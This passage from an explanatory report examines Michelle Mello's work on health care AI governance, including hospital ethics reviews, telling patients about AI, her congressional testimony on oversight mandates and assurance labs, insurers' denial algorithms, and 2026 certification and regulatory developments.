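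The team expected the tool to affect about 1,400 patients a year and to pay for itself. Part of the projected profit came from testing people who would turn out not to have the disease, which gives the hospital a financial reason to tolerate false alarms. The tool was meant partly to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who were not white men, but most of the patients screened would be white. The ethics reviewers couldn't tell whether there would be enough other patients to measure any benefit or harm to them. They also worried that once the predictions were in the medical record, people would use them for other purposes.

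The reviewers recommended going ahead, and the tool was one of two out of six that advanced to implementation. Callahan and colleagues explain why three of the other four did not, citing mainly money and scale. A tool for detecting heart attacks in the emergency room would have helped too few patients to justify its cost, and one for cancer patients required hiring nurses. A sepsis model needed outside funding, partly because of the cost of the cases it would miss. The ethicists had raised concerns about all six tools, including the two that advanced.

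This fits Mello's testimony to the House that her team's recommendations usually lead to better monitoring and training and seldom halt a tool. Most of the problems may be fixable, or ethical objections may carry little weight against a tool that pays for itself. The published account doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

The interviews clearly can reveal risks and mistaken assumptions that a test of the model's accuracy would miss. But interviews at one wealthy hospital can't show whether such interviews prevent harm. That would take something like the Massachusetts study, comparing injuries or errors at hospitals that review their tools with those at similar hospitals that don't.

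It is also uncertain how well the process would work at other hospitals. HEAL-AI aims to help smaller and poorer hospitals, and Mello told the House that her team had designed the process with other organizations in mind. But Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that other hospitals may struggle to get the financial data, and that only the simulation is available as software. The rest depends on people with the time and skill. The New York hospitals also had a procedure but failed to carry out the part that cost the most.

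### What patients told the reviewers

Mello's team recruited 14 patients to a standing panel, which she described in an editorial in *BMJ Digital Health and AI*. According to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026), she reported that patients can participate meaningfully even on technical subjects, and that they improve the process.

The panel members receive training in how AI works, and the lab pays them for their time. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, they meet in online groups of four every couple of months to discuss one proposed tool. Beforehand, the ethicists send them a plain-English description of what the tool does, how well it performs and how it might affect patients and staff. A moderator then asks them to think aloud about what could go wrong and what they would want done about it.

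The training helps patients ask better questions, but it also makes them less representative of the hospital's other patients, who have never attended a class on AI. A panel of 14 can reveal a concern that the experts overlooked, but it is much too small to estimate how common that concern is.

The patients Mello has interviewed are hopeful about AI, but she told the House that they also send a "stern message: We expect you to keep us safe." They had more specific questions about ambient scribes, which listen to a clinic visit and draft the medical note. In a September 2026 podcast, which Duff-Brown (2026) introduces in *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*, Mello said patients wanted to know where the information from the conversation goes, who keeps it and how it is used. They also recognized that scribes save doctors time. The trial participants in her 2018 survey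 had similar worries about where their data might go.

Duff-Brown writes that listening to patients also changed Mello's mind about whether to tell them that AI is involved in their care. She probably came to favor telling them more, given the questions they asked her.

### Should hospitals tell patients about AI?

Mello, Char and Xu had set out a position on disclosure in *JAMA* in July 2025. They started from the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient deciding whether to accept a treatment. Doctors don't usually mention the software that reads an electrocardiogram or calculates a risk score, even though it affects their decisions. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes their reason for making AI an exception, which is that many patients would think differently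 about their care if they knew AI had guided it. In the surveys they cite, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

Their article concerns tools that a human oversees. They argue that the case for telling patients about a tool depends mainly on how much physical harm an error could do and whether patients could act on the information. The first consideration overlaps with the framework Mello and Guha had proposed for judging liability risk.

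The main opposing view is that AI is one more source of advice, like a textbook or a colleague, and that the doctor remains responsible for the decision. Glenn Cohen, Mello's coauthor on medical privacy, tentatively concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention AI that had helped them reach a recommendation. Another worry is that notices will alarm patients without helping them. Mello discussed the tension between openness and anxiety on a *JAMA* podcast, and argued for spending a reasonable amount on educating patients, according to Stanford Law School's *Navigating Transparency and Trust With AI in Health Care*. The dispute continued in September 2026, when *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covered a debate among a hospital executive, the head of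 a health technology company and a cardiologist at a federal research agency.

Platt (2026), who studies public attitudes to health data, reports a national survey in which 95.2% of respondents wanted to know when AI was used in health care, and 62.7% called this very important. A Pew survey in June 2026 also found that most Americans want providers to tell them when they use AI (Mukherjee, 2026).

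*Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) notes that only 16% of the 3,488 adults in the Pew survey said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey, 81% of doctors said AI was used in their practice. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the doctors' survey counted 17 different uses, some of which a patient would never see. But they make it likely that many patients have had AI involved in their care without knowing.

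These surveys are better evidence that people want to know about AI than that knowing would change their decisions, which is the test in informed consent law. A line about AI in the admission forms might satisfy most of the people who want notice while telling them almost nothing. The two considerations in the *JAMA* article are more useful, although they can support opposite conclusions. A patient who learns about an ambient scribe can ask the doctor to turn it off, but the physical danger is usually small. The danger is much greater with a hospital-wide sepsis alert, but a seriously ill patient in a hospital bed can do very little about it.

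## Legal argument and advice to lawmakers

### Public health laws as experiments

Before she advised Congress on AI, Mello spent years studying public health law, which covers measures such as smoking bans, seat-belt rules and vaccination requirements. In a 2014 Stanford Law School profile, she described a "life cycle" she wanted these laws to follow. Lawmakers would try a measure if they had good reason to expect a benefit, study its effects, and then improve or drop it. Other places could copy what worked. She admitted that most lawmaking doesn't happen this way.

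Mello used the phaseout of leaded gasoline as her model. Carmakers and scientists had argued over whether removing the lead would lower blood lead levels. Federal regulators phased it out gradually, and researchers found that blood lead levels fell as the amount of lead in gasoline did. She used New York City's ban on large sugary drinks as a warning. Opponents mocked Mayor Michael Bloomberg as a nanny in a newspaper advertisement, and the courts struck down the ban.

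Mello suspected that opposition to public health laws usually fades once people see that the laws work and intrude less than expected. Her examples were laws on workplace smoking, seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Helmets are a poor example, since many states weakened their helmet laws after Congress stopped penalizing states without them. The smoking and seat belt laws survived, so they can't show how often unpopular laws gain support. A one-year grant of $198,029 in 2014, listed in the Greenwall Foundation's *Understanding the Lifecycle of the Perceived Legitimacy of Public Health Laws*, funded work on the question. Stephanie Morain and Mello had reported in *Health Affairs* in 2013 that Americans broadly supported laws aimed at unhealthy behavior, but preferred measures that made healthy choices easier, such as menu labels, to coercive ones.

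Mello took a similar approach to COVID-19. In 2020, before any vaccine was available, she, Ross Silverman and Saad Omer published *Ensuring Uptake of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper set out conditions that a state should meet before requiring vaccination. One was that the state had first tried voluntary vaccination for a limited time and too few people had come forward.

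Mello's advice to Congress resembles the life cycle in that she wanted rules that regulators could revise as they learned more, though she didn't mention this work in either of her testimonies on AI.

### The 2024 Senate testimony

Mello told the Senate Finance Committee that rules about algorithms alone would miss much of the danger. Preventing car accidents, she said, takes licensed drivers and rules of the road as well as design standards. For example, a language model can draft replies to patients' emails, and its developer may assume that doctors will edit the drafts carefully. Whether they do depends on how much time the hospital gives them and what information they have. She therefore wanted federal standards for both the tools and the organizations that use them.

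She also warned Congress against writing detailed standards into a statute, since nobody could know what the right ones would be two years later. Instead, experts would agree on the standards and update them, and federal programs would require hospitals to follow them. Medicare could do this through its conditions of participation, which hospitals must already meet to receive its payments. The Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit, inspects hospitals for compliance. A new condition could require each hospital to vet any AI tool that affects patient care and have a plan for monitoring it.

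This approach needs a statute that is vague about the standards but clear about who may set them. Mello asked Congress to state explicitly which agencies had authority over health care AI, because courts were increasingly refusing to infer such powers. Her argument grew stronger in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Mello often returned to Medicare's conditions. She recommended them both to Senator Marsha Blackburn, who asked how standards could keep up with the technology, and to Senator Mark Warner, who asked what to do about automation bias. She told Warner that the conditions should require hospitals to examine how staff interact with a model under the pressures of their actual jobs.

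### Research review as a model

Mello's precedent for her AI proposal was the Common Rule, which makes federal research money conditional on review by a board. The government sets the criteria, and the board, often a local one, applies them. Her proposal has the same structure but uses Medicare payments instead of research grants.

Researchers have long complained that review boards are slow and inconsistent. Boards at different hospitals have demanded conflicting changes to the same study, and approval can take months. Since 2020, the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies that span several American institutions to use a single board. There is also little evidence on how well boards protect research participants. In its 2023 report *Institutional Review Boards*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, urged regulators to work out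 how to measure that protection.

The Common Rule is therefore good evidence that a funding condition can make institutions set up review committees, but much weaker evidence that the committees prevent harm. AI would also be harder to review in some ways, because a study follows a written plan and eventually ends, while a hospital may use an AI tool indefinitely as the developer keeps changing it.

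The move to single boards suggests how to avoid some of the waste. If 50 hospitals want the same sepsis model, one body can test its accuracy for all of them, and each hospital only has to examine how its own nurses will use the alerts. Mello proposed much the same division of work in 2024, with AI assurance labs doing the shared testing.

### AI assurance labs

Mello asked Congress to pay for a network of AI assurance labs, which would test health AI tools and help set standards for organizations that can't do so themselves.

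Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, asked the witnesses who should validate medical AI. He had considered other AI systems, the courts, and medical societies such as the American College of Cardiology, which he found the most convincing option. Mello replied that software can check for some problems, such as bias, but people have to check for many others. She didn't think the medical societies were fully able to do this and recommended assurance labs. Mark Sendak, who co-leads a group that helps health systems adopt AI, said every organization also needed to govern AI locally. Cassidy answered that a small rural hospital "isn't going to do it."

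Mello largely agreed with Cassidy about rural hospitals. In written answers to Senators Chuck Grassley and John Cornyn, she said it was unrealistic to expect these hospitals to develop much AI expertise soon, even with financial help. She said they could train their staff and plan how a tool would fit into daily work, while larger organizations did the technical evaluation. She suggested that Congress subsidize useful tools through grants, tax credits or higher payments for care, so that patients wouldn't face surcharges for AI.

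In 2024, several Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee objected that the labs could let large technology companies and hospital systems judge their smaller competitors' products. Many of the likely judges belonged to the Coalition for Health AI, whose work Mello had praised to the Senate. The objection is serious because the organizations that know most about medical AI often build or sell it. Public funding would make a lab less dependent on developers' fees, but the lab would still need strict rules about who could evaluate whose product.

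### Insurers' algorithms

Mello ended her Senate testimony by asking the committee not to forget insurers. Her main concern was Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide Medicare coverage to more than 31 million people. These plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, but they can require approval first, a process called prior authorization.

Some plans used an algorithm from NaviHealth to help decide how much care older patients should receive after leaving the hospital. A human reviewer officially made the decision after considering the output, but Mello said reviewers had little freedom to overrule it. She gave the Senate Finance Committee a more extreme example that didn't involve AI, a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleging that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each of an algorithm's denials.

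A new federal rule required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on the patient's individual circumstances and to have a medical professional review denials. Mello thought the rule left too much open. It didn't specify how much freedom the reviewer must have, whether an algorithm must consider things like help at home, or whether the insurer must disclose the algorithm. She and Sherri Rose discussed insurers' algorithms in *Denial*, a 2024 article in *JAMA Health Forum*. In her written answers to the senators, Mello suggested that regulators might set out when a reviewer must contact the patient's family or care team before confirming a denial.

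Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted to ban the algorithms from coverage decisions until Medicare could verify that they followed its rules, while Mello asked for clearer rules and close audits. When Senator Ron Wyden asked what his staff should look for in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, she told the staff not to rely on how often patients won appeals, because Medicaid patients seldom appeal and an insurer could look accurate while making many mistakes. She advised the staff to ask reviewers, confidentially if possible, what would happen to them if they overruled the algorithm.

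In Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026), Mello described an "arms race" between insurers and hospitals. She explained that insurers use AI to approve simple requests and draft denials for harder ones, while hospitals use it to fill in forms and write appeals. Stanford doesn't have enough staff to appeal every denial, so it has a tool that picks out those most likely to be reversed. About half of appealed denials are overturned, she said. Hospitals choose which denials to appeal, so this doesn't mean that half of all denials are wrong.

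She also explained how a reviewer with real authority could still approve bad denials. The AI presents a conclusion with reasons, so the reviewer starts from a denial and has to search the file for grounds to overturn it. An insurer could make this worse by instructing the model to summarize requests unfavorably, and outsiders can't see those instructions. The law requires a human to review a denial, but a reviewer can comply by reading the summary and clicking a button.

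Mello is fairly sympathetic to insurers. They need to keep premiums down, they usually can't see the patient's full medical record, and AI can quickly find a missing item that would otherwise delay approval. She has urged policymakers not to halt everything. The strongest argument for stricter rules may be that some patients can do little about a wrongful denial. Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* that the federal law on employer health plans limits what patients can recover and overrides much state law. Monahan also cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

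Mello wants the agency that runs Medicare to police insurers' algorithms, but the agency is having trouble with its own new trial of AI in prior authorization. Officials say that such checks can reduce fraud and control costs, but Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients complained of errors, delays and red tape.

States are turning to AI for Medicaid too, because a new law requires many adults to prove that they work or qualify for an exemption. In a 2026 article described in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026), Mello and Himaja Nagireddy recommend using AI for tasks such as reading a pay stub or checking a county's unemployment rate. They consider it riskier to let AI judge whether someone is too ill to work. They also want more competition among vendors.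 Thirty states planned to keep their existing vendors, and 16 of those states used a company whose earlier eligibility software had made errors that prompted complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

### The 2025 House testimony

In September 2025, Mello asked a House subcommittee for much of the same regulation but presented it as a way to increase adoption. She argued that companies were inventing plenty of AI tools, but hospitals were slow to use them largely because doctors and patients didn't trust them. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, H. Morgan Griffith, had opened the hearing by praising the Trump administration's efforts to streamline AI regulation, though he also called for proper oversight (Griffith, 2025, *Chairman H. Morgan Griffith Opening Statement*).

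Her main requests changed as follows:

| Subject | Senate, 2024 | House, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance process | Required for health care organizations | Required for health care organizations and insurers |
| Developers | Must disclose key information | Must disclose key information |
| Assurance labs | Congress should fund a network | No request |
| Independent research | No request | Federal support for studies of tools in use |
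| Payment | Subsidies, in written answers only | Medicare and Medicaid should help cover costs |
| FDA | Clear authority to set AI standards | Broader powers and less outdated procedures |

Mello didn't explain why she had dropped the assurance labs. In her House testimony, she mentioned the Coalition for Health AI only in a footnote, for its work on model cards. These short documents describe how a system was built and tested and where it performs badly. She gave the example of an ambient scribe that makes more mistakes when a patient brings a relative or discusses more than two health problems. A hospital that knew this could tell its doctors to check those notes more carefully.

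Mello argued that the FDA's powers over medical devices, which date from the 1970s, don't cover most health care AI, including many tools that affect patient safety. For the tools it does regulate, the agency has to use procedures that don't suit software that has hundreds of uses or keeps changing after approval.

Distrust is probably only part of the reason for low adoption. Mello noted that hospitals had mostly bought administrative tools such as scribes, and she took this as a sign of distrust, but money could explain much of this pattern. Many administrative tools save time or bring in revenue, while many other tools, as she acknowledged, don't save hospitals money and can be costly to monitor. It is also uncertain whether mandatory review would increase trust, since a good review will sometimes show that a tool works badly.

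### How much do hospitals vet AI?

Mello told the House that most health care organizations and insurers do little vetting of AI tools before using them. The best national figures on hospitals are somewhat more encouraging. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had tested for bias.

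So most hospitals that used such models reported at least some local testing. Mello could still be right that the testing was usually slight, because a hospital could answer yes after a brief check. The survey also didn't cover insurers. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test their models, which supports her concern about poorer hospitals. She has said that hospitals are adopting AI tools "faster than they can realistically evaluate them," according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight*. This is compatible with low adoption overall, since even a few new tools a year can be too many for a hospital with nobody to test them.

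### The case against a mandate

The main objection to a mandate is its cost. A hospital with no data scientists would have to hire some, pay a consultant or give up on AI, and patients in poor areas could lose access to useful tools. Sendak told the Senate Finance Committee that safety requirements helped only the few organizations already using AI, and that most hospitals first needed equipment, training and technical help. Senator Ron Johnson was more worried about central control. He preferred many competing AI systems that could check one another, with doctors free to use their own judgment.

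Mello replies that a hospital too poor to check a tool may also be too poor to notice when it harms someone. She doesn't want rural patients to face greater risks from AI than patients elsewhere. She would let the standards change over time to protect innovation. She also thinks that more trustworthy tools will sell better.

Her answer on cost was more convincing in 2024, when she paired the mandate with publicly funded labs. Higher Medicare and Medicaid payments could help a rural hospital pay for monitoring but wouldn't supply the experts. Congress could reduce the burden by phasing in the requirement, starting with tools that can cause serious physical harm. Requiring only that every hospital have a process would be cheaper, but some hospitals would probably comply with unread paperwork.

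### Certification and regulation in 2026

In 2024 Mello suggested that the Joint Commission develop a certification for hospitals' use of AI. By June 2026 it had one, which its leaders said would suit both large systems and small rural clinics (Olsen 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The first health system to earn it, Hackensack Meridian Health, had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The certification is voluntary, and this first case is consistent with it mainly attracting organizations that are already well prepared.

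Mello discussed this problem on the September 2026 podcast that Duff-Brown introduces. She found it hard to imagine every organization overseeing AI properly unless the law required it, and said the country could not justify letting hospitals use AI with "very little vetting and no oversight". Medicaid cuts make the cost harder for rural hospitals to bear. Developers promise their products will pay for themselves, and Mello thought this was probably true of some, particularly billing tools.

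Congress has not adopted the mandate she requested, and some federal rules have loosened. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government's health IT office removed 14 of its criteria for certifying health software and revised seven more to make certification easier. Yet health care organizations have asked for federal help with governance and with evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Medicare's agency has made clinical AI a top priority, but *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) found that questions about evidence, safety and human oversight remained open.

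States are trying a different approach with "sandboxes", programs that let companies test AI under supervision. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI argues that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. Mello had asked the House to fund research on whether such tools work. Sandboxes could provide some of this evidence if states publish failures as well as successes.

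The newest problem is agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Mello has written about the possible benefits and risks of Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, and on the podcast she discussed why the danger of physical injury makes agents in health care different from those elsewhere. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the American Medical Association published its own guidance on agents in October 2026, in the absence of federal rules.

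Mello's proposal also wouldn't cover all agents. A Medicare condition can require a hospital to review the agents it uses, but it can't bind a company that offers one directly to patients. According to the *JAMA* report that Mello co-wrote, hundreds of thousands of consumer health apps already exist, and most avoid regulatory scrutiny because their makers market them as low-risk wellness products.
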